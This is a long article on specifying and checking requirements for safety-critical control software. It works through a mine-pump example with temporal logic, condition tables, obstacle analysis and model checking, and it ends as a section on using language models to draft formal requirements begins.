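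Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at all times", and F≤2 means "at some moment in the next 2 seconds". An engineer translating the pump's rule by hand might write

G (Methane ≥ 1.1 → F≤2 Off)

This is too weak. It requires the output to be off at some moment, but not to stay off, so a motor that switched off for an instant every 2 seconds would comply. A stronger formula uses H≤2, which means "throughout the last 2 seconds":

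G (H≤2 (Methane ≥ 1.1) → Off)

This formula requires the output to be off once the reading has been at 1.1% or more for 2 seconds, and to stay off until the reading falls below 1.1%. It requires nothing after a one-second spike, whereas the first formula requires the output to go off at least briefly. "Within 2 seconds" could mean either, and the engineers can require both.

The other notations can also express the second formula. In SCR, DUR(c) is the length of time that c has been true, so the output must be off when DUR(Methane ≥ 1.1) is at least 2 seconds. In RSML, the condition compares the current time with the time the gas machine entered Stop. TCAS II needed only three kinds of time expression: the earlier value of a variable, whether a condition was true earlier, and the time since the system entered a state.

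Engineers who prefer not to write formulas can use sentence patterns. Darif and colleagues describe a set by Konrad and Cheng. The writer chooses a scope, such as "globally" or "after", and then a phrase, such as "it is never the case that P holds". For the pump, P would be "the reading has been at 1.1% or more for 2 seconds and the output is on". Temporal logic is most useful for short properties like this one, which a tool can check against the full set of tables.

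### Cost and readability

Many engineers object that formal notations cost too much and exclude the people who understand the process. Mavin and colleagues argue that translating requirements into another notation can introduce errors and create a language barrier between developers and customers. Zimmerman and colleagues say that engineers can need three to six months of training to use some formal languages effectively. If the mine's ventilation engineer cannot read the specification, nobody may notice that it assumes the wrong rate of rise for methane.

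The TCAS II experience is good evidence that formal specifications can be readable, since pilots and certification staff reviewed one for a very complex system and found real errors in it. It is weaker evidence about the effort of writing one, because university researchers did most of that work and chose ease of reading whenever it conflicted with ease of writing. Leveson and colleagues think people find more errors when a notation matches how they already think, but they acknowledge that experiments still need to test this explanation.

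Zimmerman and colleagues ran an experiment with 12 graduate students, six in computer science and six in aeronautics. In one part, the students answered questions about the same flight-mode rules presented as English text, logical formulas, logic-gate diagrams and AND/OR tables. Across the whole experiment, the two groups were about equally accurate, but the computer science students finished in about three hours and the aeronautics students in almost four. The researchers had expected knowledge of aircraft to help more than it did. They did not time the students formally, but the difference in time suggests that even readable notations take more effort for engineers who are new to state machines.

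Heitmeyer and Bharadwaj report that specifying and analysing two moderately complex military systems with SCR took one person-month each. Their laboratory had developed the method and its tools, so a company using SCR for the first time will probably need longer.

### What industry uses, and how to choose

When Zimmerman and colleagues designed their experiment, most industrial specifications were plain text. The review by Darif and colleagues shows how far structured English has spread since. It covers 133 studies published between 2000 and May 2024 on controlled natural languages, which restrict the vocabulary and grammar of ordinary language. EARS stands out for its wide use in industry, but only 21 of the studies reported any industrial use of their approach. About half of the studies offered a tool.

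The evidence that these languages work is also weak. A quarter of the studies reported no validation, another 35% used only illustrative examples, and 24% included an industrial case study. Only five studies focused on safety requirements. Cars were nevertheless the most common specific application, perhaps because the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 recommends at least a semi-formal notation for safety requirements. The review excluded commercial tools not described in peer-reviewed work, so it probably understates industrial use.

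From their reading of the studies, Darif and colleagues judge requirement patterns, which are templates with guidance and examples, to be the most effective kind of controlled language. Their review did not test the kinds against each other. For a safety-critical controller, whether a tool can analyse the sentences may matter more. *Just Formal Enough* (2017) describes a tool that checks whether any controller could satisfy a given set of EARS requirements.

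The choice of notation depends on what the specification must convey and who must check it. Reviewers of TCAS II found some errors in the diagrams and others in the tables, so Leveson and colleagues recommend a mixture. For the mine pump, an EARS sentence would suit the methane stop, because the shift supervisor has to understand and accept it. A condition table would suit the motor output, because a missing case leaves a visible gap in a row. A diagram becomes worthwhile when the pump has more modes, such as calibration and evacuation, and people need to see how it can switch between them. The 2-second limit should also be written as a formula if a tool will check it.

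When the same behaviour is written in several notations, the versions can become inconsistent after a change. RSML reduces this risk by basing its diagrams and tables on a single underlying model. If the mine's engineers write the versions separately, they need to name one as authoritative and update the others whenever it changes.

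## Specifying the response to bad data, late data and failed equipment

The tables for the mine pump define a response to methane readings above and below 1.1%, but they don't define one for a reading that never arrives. Most first drafts have gaps like this. Van Lamsweerde and Letier observe in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* that early goals and assumptions tend to be too ideal because they rely on people, devices and software always behaving as expected.

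Reviewers may not notice what a specification leaves out. *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, 2000) cites experiments in which people who had an incomplete description of a problem did worse than people who had no description. In one experiment, even experts overlooked information missing from fault trees, although they could be expected to know it.

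### Triggers that cover every case

*Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification* (Jaffe and Leveson, 1989) treats each requirement as a trigger and an output. The software must produce the output when the trigger occurs and at no other time. The trigger can refer only to things the software can observe, mainly the values and arrival times of its inputs.

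A trigger needs limits on time as well as value. "The methane reading is below 1.1%" is incomplete, because an hour-old reading would satisfy it. "No reading for 2 seconds" is also incomplete, because it does not define when the 2 seconds begin. They could begin at the last reading, or at start-up if there has not been one yet.

Together, the triggers must also cover every possibility. For triggers *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, *T*₁ ∨ *T*₂ ∨ … ∨ *T*ₙ must always be true. If one requirement applies when an input is greater than 5, others must apply when it is 5 or less and when there is no input. In a state machine, this must hold separately in each state.

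A bad specification can easily satisfy this rule. Suppose the pump has two requirements: set the motor output to off if the methane reading is 1.1% or more, and otherwise follow the water level. These cover every possibility, but a sensor that sends no reading falls under "otherwise", so the pump could run in undetected methane.

The rule is useful only if the triggers include the assumptions behind them. Suppose pumping requires a methane reading that is below 1.1%, within the sensor's range and arrived less than 2 seconds ago. The writer must then specify what happens when a reading is too high, out of range or late. A tool can check that these cases are covered, but only for assumptions that the writer has included.

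### What to check for each input and output

*Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, 1991) defined 26 criteria in terms of a state machine. Leveson's group later extended them to more than 60. Robyn Lutz condensed them into 16 plain-English questions in Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues' *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*.

The specification must define a response to values outside the expected range of every input. Discarding such values is risky because they may be real. Jaffe and Leveson cite a press report that a computer suppressed evidence of the Antarctic ozone hole for six years because its programmers had assumed that such large deviations were errors. A methane reading above the top of the sensor's range should therefore stop the pump.

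Expected inputs also need timeouts, including inputs that should result from the software's own commands. In a steel plant, a failed power supply left a furnace's digital thermometer reading zero. The controller commanded full heat, which should have brought the furnace to its working temperature within an hour. The software did not check whether the reading was rising, and after four hours the furnace had burned out.

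Old data can be as harmful as missing data. During a test on a B-1A bomber, someone pressed the switch to close the weapons bay door while a mechanical device was holding it open. The door closed unexpectedly several hours later, when maintenance staff removed the device. The remedy was a time limit on all commands. A supervisor's order to start the mine pump should also expire if methane blocks it, so that the pump does not start when the gas clears. Leveson's specification language, SpecTRM-RL, handles old readings by giving an input the value "obsolete" after a stated time.

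The specification also needs a maximum rate for each input and a response for when the input exceeds it. Even a slow input needs a limit, because a broken switch can send far more signals than a person could. An Australian bank reportedly lost a great deal of money when its central computer could not keep up and its cash machines paid out regardless of customers' balances. Overloaded software can warn someone, signal the sender to slow down, ignore a channel, work less accurately or drop some functions. The pump controller could drop its event log but never its methane stop. The controller should wait before returning to normal, or the same conditions may overload it again.

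Leveson writes that most accidents happen during start-up, shutdown or a change of operating mode. In one chemical plant, a computer counted the revolutions of a pump that fed a reactor. Staff took the computer offline to change the software, and when it came back, it resumed the count where it had left off, so the reactor received too much material. After a restart, software should therefore treat the state of the process as unknown until new inputs arrive.

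Most actions and alarms need a counterpart that reverses them. If software warns an air traffic controller that an aircraft is too low, it should also report when the aircraft is back at a safe altitude. The conditions for reversing an alarm can be complicated and may depend on whether anyone has acknowledged it. In the mine, a lower methane reading could clear the gas alarm, but it should not cancel an order to evacuate.

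Every hazardous state needs a dependable path to a safe one. If all the paths depend on the same input, the system can't reach a safe state once that input is lost. Jaffe and Leveson call the loss a hard failure mode if it blocks the paths from every hazardous state, and a soft one if it blocks them only from some. A weapon should have hard failure modes on the path to launch, so that it can't be fired without authorisation. A fail-safe system should have neither kind on the path to safety. In the draft for the pump, only a high methane reading can stop the motor before the sump is empty. A timeout adds a path that doesn't need a reading.

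Leveson reports that engineers who used the criteria on radar systems and the Japanese module of the space station told the criteria's developers that they found them very useful but hard to apply as a checklist. Using the criteria, Leveson found that her own specification of an altitude switch wrongly combined two sets of modes that could apply at the same time. Lutz, Helmer and colleagues, in *Safety Analysis of Requirements for a Product Family*, adapted a safety checklist to the four-variable model and used it on aircraft displays.

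Jaffe and Leveson concede that a complete specification is "large, tedious, and unwieldy". They suggest using the hazard analysis to decide which outputs need this much detail.

### Searching for obstacles

A methane sensor stuck at 0.3% would pass most of these checks, because its readings are within range and on time. The steel plant could have caught its faulty thermometer because heating should raise the temperature. Pumping water does not change the methane level, so it provides no similar check on the methane sensor. The criteria can reveal some missing functions, such as a way to cancel an alarm, but may miss others because they start from what the specification already contains.

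Van Lamsweerde and Letier start from the goals instead. An obstacle is a condition that would prevent a goal from being met. If *G* is the goal and *Dom* is what the engineers know about the domain, then *O* is an obstacle when

{*O*, *Dom*} ⊨ ¬*G*

and *O* is consistent with *Dom*, meaning that it could actually happen.

For the pump, the goal is that the motor is off whenever methane is at 1.5% or more. Its negation is that at some moment the motor is running in that much methane. The analyst then asks what has to be true for the goal to hold:

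- A methane reading reaches the software in time.
- The reading is close enough to the true concentration.
- The software sets the output to off.
- The motor stops when the output is off.

Negating each condition gives a candidate obstacle, which the analyst can break down further. For example, a reading may be wrong because the sensor is stuck, flooded or hanging in fresh air. Van Lamsweerde and Letier also provide prompts for this search, such as information being unavailable, late, corrupted or out of date, or someone confusing two units of measurement.

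A set of obstacles is complete if their absence guarantees the goal:

{¬*O*₁, …, ¬*O*ₙ, *Dom*} ⊨ *G*

Whether a list of obstacles is complete depends on what the engineers know. Van Lamsweerde and Letier return to the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn when it moves along the runway. The assumption can fail because the wheels are not down, because they are blocked, or because the aircraft is aquaplaning. This list is complete only if nothing else can stop the wheels from turning. Engineers have to study the aircraft to find that out, because they can't derive it from the logic.

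The next step is to judge how likely each obstacle is and how serious its consequences would be. Van Lamsweerde and Letier leave this to other methods. Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, later developed one in which experts estimate the likelihood of the most detailed obstacles, with margins of uncertainty. The method then calculates how often the higher-level goals will be met, compares this with the required rate, and selects countermeasures by their effect and cost. The methane stop's illustrative failure probability of 0.002 per demand is a suitable target. The method's results still depend on the experts' estimates, as they do in layer-of-protection analysis.

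There are several ways to resolve an obstacle:

| Resolution | Example for the pump |
|---|---|
| Weaken the goal | Require pumping at high water only when methane is known to be low |
| Add a goal that prevents the obstacle or restores control | Cut the power elsewhere if the contactor sticks |
| Reassign responsibility | Give the methane stop to a separate controller |
| Change the surroundings | Mount the methane sensor above the water |
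| Mitigate the consequences | Get people out if the pump cannot keep up |

The last example resembles one of van Lamsweerde and Letier's. Too much water defeats the goal of keeping the mine from flooding, but an alarm and an evacuation still meet the higher goal that no miner drowns. Weakening a goal has consequences elsewhere. If the pump no longer has to run when the methane level is unknown, another part of the system has to protect people from the water.

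### The London ambulance study

Van Lamsweerde and Letier tested their method on London's computerised ambulance dispatch system, which failed twice in October and November 1992. They reconstructed the system's goals from the official inquiry's report, derived obstacles to the most detailed goals, and compared these obstacles with what had gone wrong. The obstacles covered the problems that had occurred and many that had not.

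Their published tables cover two parts of the system, which get the allocated ambulance moving and confirm that it has moved. Of the 35 entries, eight match events in 1992. For example, radio blackspots blocked messages, and crews pressed status buttons in the wrong order or not at all.

Crews also took different ambulances from the ones the computer had allocated. Van Lamsweerde and Letier derive several responses. The crew could report the change by radio, or a barrier could keep the wrong vehicle from leaving. The order printed at the ambulance station could omit the address, so that only the terminal in the allocated vehicle would show it, but this would be risky if terminals often broke down. The system could also leave the choice of vehicle to the crews.

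The study shows that the method can generate realistic failures and a wide choice of remedies. It is weaker evidence that the method would have prevented the 1992 failures, because the researchers knew what had happened and took some of the goals from the inquiry report. The 27 entries that match no reported event may still describe real dangers, but a project team would have had to decide which of them were worth spending money on.

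### The pump's failure responses

The timeout for a methane sensor that stops sending readings follows from the same illustrative figures as the 1.1% threshold. Suppose the last reading was just below 1.1%. Sensor error can account for another 0.1 points and the 10-second lag for 0.2, so the true concentration may already be 1.4%. At 0.02 points per second, it reaches 1.5% in 5 seconds. Processing and the contactor take 1 second each, so the timeout can be at most 3 seconds. With a timeout of 2 seconds, the motor stops by the time the gas reaches 1.48%. Readings arrive once a second, so two missed readings are enough to stop the pump. Each extra second of timeout would lower the usable threshold by 0.02 points.

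The controller can detect a stuck sensor more reliably by comparing it with a second sensor than by looking for readings that never change, because steady gas can also produce constant readings. Two healthy sensors side by side, with the same lag and an error of 0.1 points each, differ by at most 0.2 points. A sensor stuck at 0.3% would therefore be detected when the other rose above 0.5%, well before the threshold. With only two sensors, the controller cannot determine which one is wrong, so it has to stop the pump. A third sensor would let it ignore the one that disagreed with the other two and continue pumping.

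A flooded methane sensor may go silent, stick or give readings that look normal. If it goes silent, the missing reading stops the pump and the water rises further. The best solution is to mount the sensor above the reserve space, so that water reaches it only after everyone should have left. The controller can also disregard any sensor that the water level has reached.

If the contactor's contacts weld together, the motor keeps running after the output goes to off. A current sensor on the motor's supply would detect this, and the controller could then open another switch further upstream. After a normal methane stop, the gas may be at 1.46%, which leaves 2 seconds. After a timeout, it may be at 1.48%, which leaves only 1 second, so the upstream switch has to open within that time.

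When the computer restarts with the water high, it has no reliable information about the methane level, whether it was draining the sump or how much of the reserve is left. Resuming the countdown where it stopped would repeat the mistake made at the chemical plant. If the computer had been off for 20 minutes, 40 cubic metres of water would have come in uncounted, and the display would overstate the time left by 20 minutes.

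The original rule also restarts the motor as soon as the reading falls below 1.1%, so a reading that wavers around the threshold could switch the motor on and off every few seconds. The requirements below add an illustrative delay of one minute, which also gives the sensor time to settle after a restart. Each delay uses up 2 cubic metres of reserve, so a gas level that keeps hovering around 1.1% could force an evacuation.

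| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensor silent | If 2 seconds pass without a valid methane reading, counted from the last one or from start-up, then the pump controller shall treat methane as unknown. |
| Sensor stuck | If the two methane readings differ by more than 0.2 points, then the pump controller shall treat methane as unknown. |
| Sensor flooded | While the water is at or above the height of either methane sensor, the pump controller shall treat methane as unknown. |
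| Methane unknown | If methane becomes unknown, then the pump controller shall set the motor output to off within 1 second and alert the supervisor. |
| Motor ignores the stop | If the motor still draws current 1 second after the output goes to off, then the pump controller shall cut the power upstream within 1 second and alert the supervisor. |
| Restart or recovery | The pump controller shall keep the motor output off until valid methane readings have stayed below 1.1% for one minute. |
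| Restart with water above the low mark | When the pump controller starts, it shall treat the system as draining. |
| Reserve in use | While the pump is off and the water is above the high mark, the pump controller shall show how much time remains, using the water level or a clock that runs even when the controller is off. |

### Why "fail safe" is not a single state

Because "off" is not always safe for the pump, the right response to a failure depends on which information is missing:

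| What the controller knows | Motor | People |
|---|---|---|
| Water level but not methane | Off | Leave before the reserve fills |
| Methane is low, but water level unknown | On while a flow meter shows that water is moving | The supervisor checks the level |
| Neither | Off | Leave within the time that the last valid water level allows |

In the second case, pumping may run the sump dry and damage the pump, but leaving the motor off could flood the mine, which would be worse. If the flow stops, the controller should switch the motor off and the supervisor should find out whether the sump is empty or the pipe is blocked.

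If the pump is switched off because the methane level is unknown, the mine will eventually flood. The safe response is therefore a sequence of steps that gets everyone out before a deadline. The evacuation can also fail, so if the supervisor does not acknowledge the alarm, for example, it should sound throughout the mine. A power cut opens the contactor and stops the motor, but it would also silence the alarm and stop the timer for the deadline unless both have a battery.

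## Checking the specification before anything is built

The eight rules for failures could each contradict an earlier rule for the pump or leave some situation without a response. Before anything is built, correcting such a mistake means editing a sentence. In *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw quote a 1980s estimate that a requirements error can cost up to 200 times as much to correct during maintenance as during the requirements phase.

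These are the main checks, roughly in order of the effort it takes to set them up:

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Rules that are wrong for the process | One missing case among hundreds of rows |
| Types and units | Values a variable cannot hold; mismatched units | A wrong number in an acceptable unit |
| Completeness and consistency | Situations with no response, or with two | A single response that is dangerous |
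| Simulation | Behaviour that surprises an expert | Scenarios that nobody tries |
| Model checking | A sequence of events that breaks a safety constraint | Constraints nobody wrote; events the model leaves out |
| Realizability | Rules that no software could obey together | Rules that software can obey but that are wrong |
| Vacuity | Rules that hold only because they never apply | Rules that apply in the wrong circumstances |

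The later checks depend on the earlier ones. For example, if a table gives two answers for the same situation, a model checker may analyse a system that nobody specified.

### Expert review and type checks

Expert review doesn't require formal notation, so it can start with the first draft. It is also the only check in the table that adds new knowledge about the mine. A ventilation engineer would know that methane is lighter than air and gathers near the roof, so a sensor at floor level may read too low.

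Experts are much worse at confirming that hundreds of table rows leave nothing out. Reviewers of the Darlington nuclear plant's shutdown software had to do this by hand, in documents that weighed 40 kilograms. Parnas complained that such simple checks took too much of their time and energy and distracted them from harder safety questions. Heitmeyer and colleagues put the cost of the certification at more than $40 million in one place and several million in another, and neither figure gives the cost of the table checks separately. The Darlington review is a good reason to check tables with a tool before the detailed review, but it does not show how much money this saves.

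A type check confirms that each variable holds only values of the right kind. If the motor output can only be On or Off, a cell containing True is an error. A unit check would reject a comparison between a methane reading in percent and a limit in percentage points per second. It would not catch a sensor lag of 10 milliseconds where the engineer meant 10 seconds, because both are times.

### Checking a table by hand

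Suppose an early draft for the pump has four rules:

1. If the water is high and the methane reading is below 1.1%, the pump is on.
2. If the water is low, the pump is off.
3. If the methane reading is above 1.1%, the pump is off.
4. If the operator orders a start, the pump is on.

To check them together, divide each input into the ranges that the rules treat differently. The water can be high, low or between the marks, the methane reading can be below, at or above 1.1%, and the operator either has or has not ordered a start. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 situations. The numbers in brackets are the rules that apply:

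| Water | Methane reading | No order | Operator orders a start |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Below 1.1% | On (1) | On (1, 4) |
| High | Exactly 1.1% | **No rule** | On (4) |
| High | Above 1.1% | Off (3) | **Conflict** (3, 4) |
| Between | Below 1.1% | **No rule** | On (4) |
| Between | Exactly 1.1% | **No rule** | On (4) |
| Between | Above 1.1% | Off (3) | **Conflict** (3, 4) |
| Low | Below 1.1% | Off (2) | **Conflict** (2, 4) |
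| Low | Exactly 1.1% | Off (2) | **Conflict** (2, 4) |
| Low | Above 1.1% | Off (2, 3) | **Conflict** (2, 3, 4) |

Three situations have no rule and five have a conflict. A tool finds them with formulas. If *H* means high water, *L* low water, *O* an operator's order and *M* the methane reading, the rules turn the pump on and off under these conditions:

- On: (*H* ∧ *M* < 1.1) ∨ *O*
- Off: *L* ∨ *M* > 1.1

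The table is complete if "On ∨ Off" is always true, and consistent if "On ∧ Off" is always false. Here "On ∧ Off" simplifies to *O* ∧ (*L* ∨ *M* > 1.1), which covers the five conflicts.

That simplification relies on the water never being high and low at once. A tool that isn't given this fact will also report a conflict between rules 1 and 2. An engineer might dismiss the report as a false alarm, but if a separate float switch detects each mark, one stuck switch can make the water appear both high and low. The specification then needs a response to that combination.

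Two more cells are wrong. When the reading is exactly 1.1% and the water is high or between the marks, an operator's order starts the pump, but the safety calculation requires the output to be off at 1.1%. A tool would accept both cells because only one rule applies to each, so there is no gap or conflict.

Correcting the table takes decisions that a tool cannot make. Somebody has to decide whether an operator's order can override the gas limit. The case of low methane and water between the marks is harder, because the correct response depends on whether the system was already draining, which the table does not include. If the writer enters Off, the table will pass the check, but the pump will stop as soon as the water drops below the high mark and start again when it rises, so the sump will stay nearly full.

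The AND/OR table for the motor output already covers that situation. Including the operator requires a third case, which turns the pump on if the operator orders a start while the gas reading is below 1.1% and the water is above the low mark. This gives the gas limit priority over the operator's order.

### Table checks on the A-7

Heitmeyer and colleagues built a tool that checks SCR tables in this way and ran it on a revised version of the A-7 requirements. Two teams had already reviewed that version carefully, one made up of computer scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory and the other of the engineers who maintained the aircraft's program.

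The tool checked 36 condition tables with 98 rows and reported 19 errors, of which 17 were real, all of them missing cases. In nine, the tables covered only two of a variable's three possible values. Another three arose because the revised document used four steering phases instead of three and nobody had updated some of the tables. The researchers think the reviewers missed these errors because an overlap is visible in the table itself, while a reader can spot a missing case only by knowing every value a variable can take. The document listed those values elsewhere or not at all.

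The tool also checked three tables of mode changes, with 700 rows, and reported 57 overlaps. For example, when the aircraft was between 70° and 80° of latitude and its Doppler radar came on, the table could send the navigation system into either of two modes. Many of the overlaps were already in the prose documents the tables were based on. The researchers expected a few of the 57 to be harmless because the events involved could never happen, but they did not determine how many.

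All these checks took 245 seconds on a 1990s workstation. They were quick because the tool compared only rows that share a mode and did not work out which situations the system could reach. The result is strong evidence that a tool finds gaps that careful reviewers miss, but it doesn't show whether the rules were right, because the tool did not check that. Even a report of no overlaps is only as reliable as the tool, since an earlier version found fewer overlaps in the same tables.

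### Simulation

Some specifications are precise enough for a computer to run, so experts can see how the system would behave without reading the tables. *Modeling and Specifying Requirements for Safety-Critical Systems* (Heitmeyer, 2013) describes translating a contractor's logic equations for a Navy weapons control panel into SCR tables in less than a week. The team then connected a copy of the operators' screen to the model so that Navy staff could try it.

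A shift supervisor who simulated a short methane leak, for example, would notice immediately that the mine pump restarts by itself.

Writing the model can itself expose errors. When Heitmeyer's group modelled fault-handling software for the International Space Station, they found two serious problems in less than a week. In one, the document had swapped the actions for two modes.

### Model checking

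A simulation covers only the scenarios that somebody tries. A model checker tests a property in every state the system can reach. If the property fails, the checker usually returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

One property for the pump is

AG (*M* ≥ 1.1 → Off)

where AG means "in every state the system can reach". For the four-rule draft, the checker would return a state in which the water is high, the reading is exactly 1.1%, the operator has ordered a start and the pump is on. This is one of the wrong cells that the table check accepted.

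That property concerns only the sensor reading. To check that the motor is off before the true concentration reaches 1.5%, the model also has to include the mine, the sensor and the contactor. If the modeller lets methane jump from zero to 2% in one second, the checker will report an explosion that cannot happen, but limiting the rise too tightly will make it report success for a mine that could explode. It is therefore better to start with an environment model that allows too much and rule out behaviour only when there is reason to believe it is impossible.

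In *Model Checking Large Software Specifications* (1998), Chan, Anderson and colleagues applied the technique to a preliminary 1993 version of the TCAS II specification. They modelled most of the logic for the pilot's own aircraft in detail, but included only one other aircraft, which they modelled loosely. The model still had about 10⁶⁵ states. Their tool could handle so many because it represented sets of states as logical formulas instead of visiting each state individually.

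| Property | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The system never has a choice between two conflicting changes of state | False in an early version, true in a later one | Under identical conditions, the system could raise or lower its sensitivity |
| Exactly one rule sets the climb or descent rate shown to the pilot | False | False alarm: the loose model allowed a reversal that the full specification forbids |
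| No advice to descend below 1,000 feet | True | |
| No advice to descend faster below 1,450 feet | False | A typing error, > for ≤ |
| Advice to climb comes with a displayed rate of at least 1,500 feet per minute upwards | False | A new error |

In the new error, the system advised the pilot to descend, then to descend faster, and then to climb, while the display still showed a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. The typing error is weaker evidence for model checking, because the researchers had first noticed it by eye while translating the specification.

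Mats Heimdahl and Leveson had already found the sensitivity error with a method that needs less computation, because it compares the conditions on transitions without exploring the system's states. This is often enough, since the conditions on two transitions frequently exclude each other. When they don't, only a search of the states can show whether the system ever reaches one where both conditions hold.

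Each of these checks took one to seven minutes, but making them that fast took much more work. At first, the researchers reduced altitude to 16 possible values, which made 400 feet and 1,000 feet the same number and produced invalid results. They later found an encoding that handled realistic altitudes. They had no access to later versions of the specification, so the new error may not appear in them.

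In *Proving the Shalls*, Miller, Tribble and colleagues went further and checked all 281 of their English requirements. Their system decides which modes of an aircraft's flight guidance are active. They designed it to be typical in size and complexity, though it was not a real product. The model had 41 inputs and filled about 160 pages. They translated each requirement into logic by hand, mostly in a few minutes, and the checker ran through the whole set in under an hour on an ordinary computer.

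The team had simulated the model throughout its development, yet the checker found errors that the simulations had missed. In some cases, two modes were active at once, or no mode was active when one had to be. One class of errors came from inputs that arrived together, such as a pilot pressing a switch just as the aircraft picked up a navigation signal. The 21 relevant inputs can change in more than two million combinations in a single step, too many to simulate by hand. The team ranked the inputs by priority and used the checker to confirm that the safety properties then held.

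They could check the model so quickly because they had removed its few whole-number variables, for example by replacing a comparison between two altitudes with a single true-or-false input. This took a few hours, but the team warns that other systems may need too many such replacements to make reliably by hand. On the weapons panel, Heitmeyer had to cut more than 250 variables to 55 before checking six safety properties. Such cuts can create false alarms, so the group replayed each counterexample in the simulator to see whether it could really occur.

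A theorem prover can be used instead when there are too many states. It uses rules of logic to derive a property from the specification, with a person guiding the proof. Miller and colleagues used one to look for cases where the system does not respond to a pilot's input. They tried to prove that pressing the flight director switch always has a visible effect. The proof failed, which led them to an exception when the aircraft is flying too fast. Some of their proofs took days to construct but ran in seconds.

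### When a requirement fails

A failed check shows that a model does not satisfy a property, and people have to decide which one is wrong. The Lockheed Martin challenge problems, a public set of ten control systems inspired by real aircraft software, are a good test of this. Each comes with English requirements and a model in Simulink, a graphical tool for designing control systems. Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020), in *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, used FRET to formalise the requirements and checked the models against them.

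The researchers formalised 69 of the 74 requirements. Two of the other five were too unclear to interpret, even with a control engineer's help. The checker could analyse 64, and found 23 true and 23 false. The remaining 18 were undecided, many of them in models with square roots, matrices or a neural network. Some of the 23 failures came from the requirements and others from simplifications that the checker needed, so they can't all be counted as design errors. When the researchers specified only that a cosine lies between −1 and 1, for example, the checker produced a counterexample in which cos(0) = 0.

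One requirement concerned an autopilot mode that holds the aircraft's roll angle. If the angle is above 30 degrees when the mode starts, the autopilot must hold 30 degrees in the same direction. The team needed three attempts to express this in FRET. The first version applied the rule only at the moment its condition became true, and the second applied it for as long as the condition lasted. The third tied the rule to the start of the mode, and the checker then found a case in which the model held the angle from just before the mode started.

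The team rewrote the requirement to describe what the model did, and it passed, though they still believed the model was faulty or incomplete. Miller and colleagues also rewrote requirements after failures, for example to add that a switch has no effect if a more urgent event happens at the same time. Such changes can be legitimate, but they guarantee a pass whether or not the behaviour is safe. If someone rewrites the mine's gas limit to match the model, the ventilation engineer should have to approve the new wording.

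### Whether any software could comply

A set of requirements is realizable if some program could obey all of them whatever the environment does within the stated assumptions. The program has to choose each output using only the inputs it has received so far. Realizability is harder to show than the existence of some sequence of inputs and outputs that satisfies every rule, because the software cannot choose the inputs.

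Two Lockheed Martin requirements fail this test. Both apply when an autopilot is in its transition state:

- If the pilot is in control, it must change to standby.
- If the system is supported and the sensor data are good, it must change to nominal operation.

Both conditions can be true at once, and then no program can obey both requirements. Mavridou and colleagues discovered the conflict when a model failed the second requirement, but they could understand it without the model. Adding "and the pilot is not in control" to the second requirement removed the conflict. FRET has since gained a realizability check that can find such conflicts without a model and identify the smallest sets of requirements that cause them.

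A completeness and consistency check would also find this pair of rules, because they conflict in a single situation. Other conflicts develop over time. Suppose an alarm in the mine must sound ten minutes before methane reaches 1.5%, and at no other time. Every row of a table could have exactly one response, and the requirement would still be impossible to meet. At 0.02 percentage points per second, the gas can rise from zero to 1.5% in 75 seconds, so the alarm would have to sound before the software could detect the leak.

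If the writer deletes "and at no other time", the rule becomes realizable, because an alarm that never stops would satisfy it. Everyone would ignore that alarm, so a requirement can pass this check without being sensible.

### Rules that never apply

A rule of the form "if *A*, then *B*" is true whenever *A* is false. If *A* can never happen, the rule is vacuous, and a model checker will report it as true whatever *B* requires.

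If a modeller gives the methane sensor a range of 0% to 1%, the property AG (*M* ≥ 1.1 → Off) passes even when the specification contains no methane stop. A vacuity check exposes the mistake by testing whether the reading can ever reach 1.1%. The mistake may be in the model, or the mine may have bought the wrong sensor.

Mavridou and colleagues ran this kind of check on the Lockheed Martin autopilot and found a mode that the system could never enter, so any requirement that applied only in that mode would have passed automatically. Chan and colleagues used a similar test on their model of the environment to confirm that the aircraft's altimeter could still become either valid or invalid from any state. If it had been permanently valid, the checks would have left out every altimeter failure.

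Contradictory assumptions have the same effect, as they do in a satisfaction argument. If one engineer assumes that every leak lasts at least an hour and another assumes that none lasts more than half an hour, every rule about leaks passes because no leak can meet both assumptions.

### Assumptions inside the checks

Every tool-based check compares the specification with itself or with statements people have supplied, so none can show that those statements are true of the mine.

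Suppose the modeller enters 0.01 percentage points per second as the fastest rise in methane, when the true figure is 0.02. The highest safe threshold then appears to be 1.27%, so the checker would approve a threshold of 1.2%. The proof would be correct for the slower rise, but in the real mine the motor could run until methane reached 1.56%.

The properties can contain assumptions too. The TCAS II property about descending faster below 1,450 feet applies only when the altimeter's status is valid, and it refers to the altimeter's reading, not the aircraft's true height, so a proof would not cover an altimeter that reports a wrong height as valid. Chan and colleagues also often found it unclear which properties to check, and chose theirs from published documents and their own knowledge of the system.

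Miller and colleagues started from properties in a hazard analysis and a fault tree, which is better because it links each check to a way of causing harm. For the mine, constraints C-1 to C-7 would provide the same link. The assumptions behind each proof belong in the specification's record of assumptions, so that specialists can check them against the real mine.

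## Using language models to draft and formalise requirements

A model checker can test only properties that somebody has written as formulas. Writing them takes manual work even in NASA's workflow around FRET, according to *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025). Engineers rewrite their prose in FRETish, then need expertise in several other tools to connect the result to a design. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write text in response to instructions, can now draft much of this material. Engineers use such models for four tasks:

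| Task | Example for the pump | Check that does not rely on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Propose hazards and unsafe control actions | The supervisor restarts the pump before the gas has cleared | Comparison with a list that people made separately |
| Rewrite prose as structured sentences | "If the methane reading reaches 1.1%, then the pump controller shall…" | A parser checks the grammar, and an engineer judges example traces |
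| Translate sentences into temporal logic | G (Methane ≥ 1.1 → Off) | A parser, example traces, and a tool that compares the formula with one written by hand |
| Explain a counterexample | "The operator's order started the pump" | Replaying the counterexample without the supposed cause |

A trace lists the system's values at each moment, like a log of a pump's behaviour. An engineer can decide whether a trace is acceptable without being able to read the formula.

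### Proposing hazards

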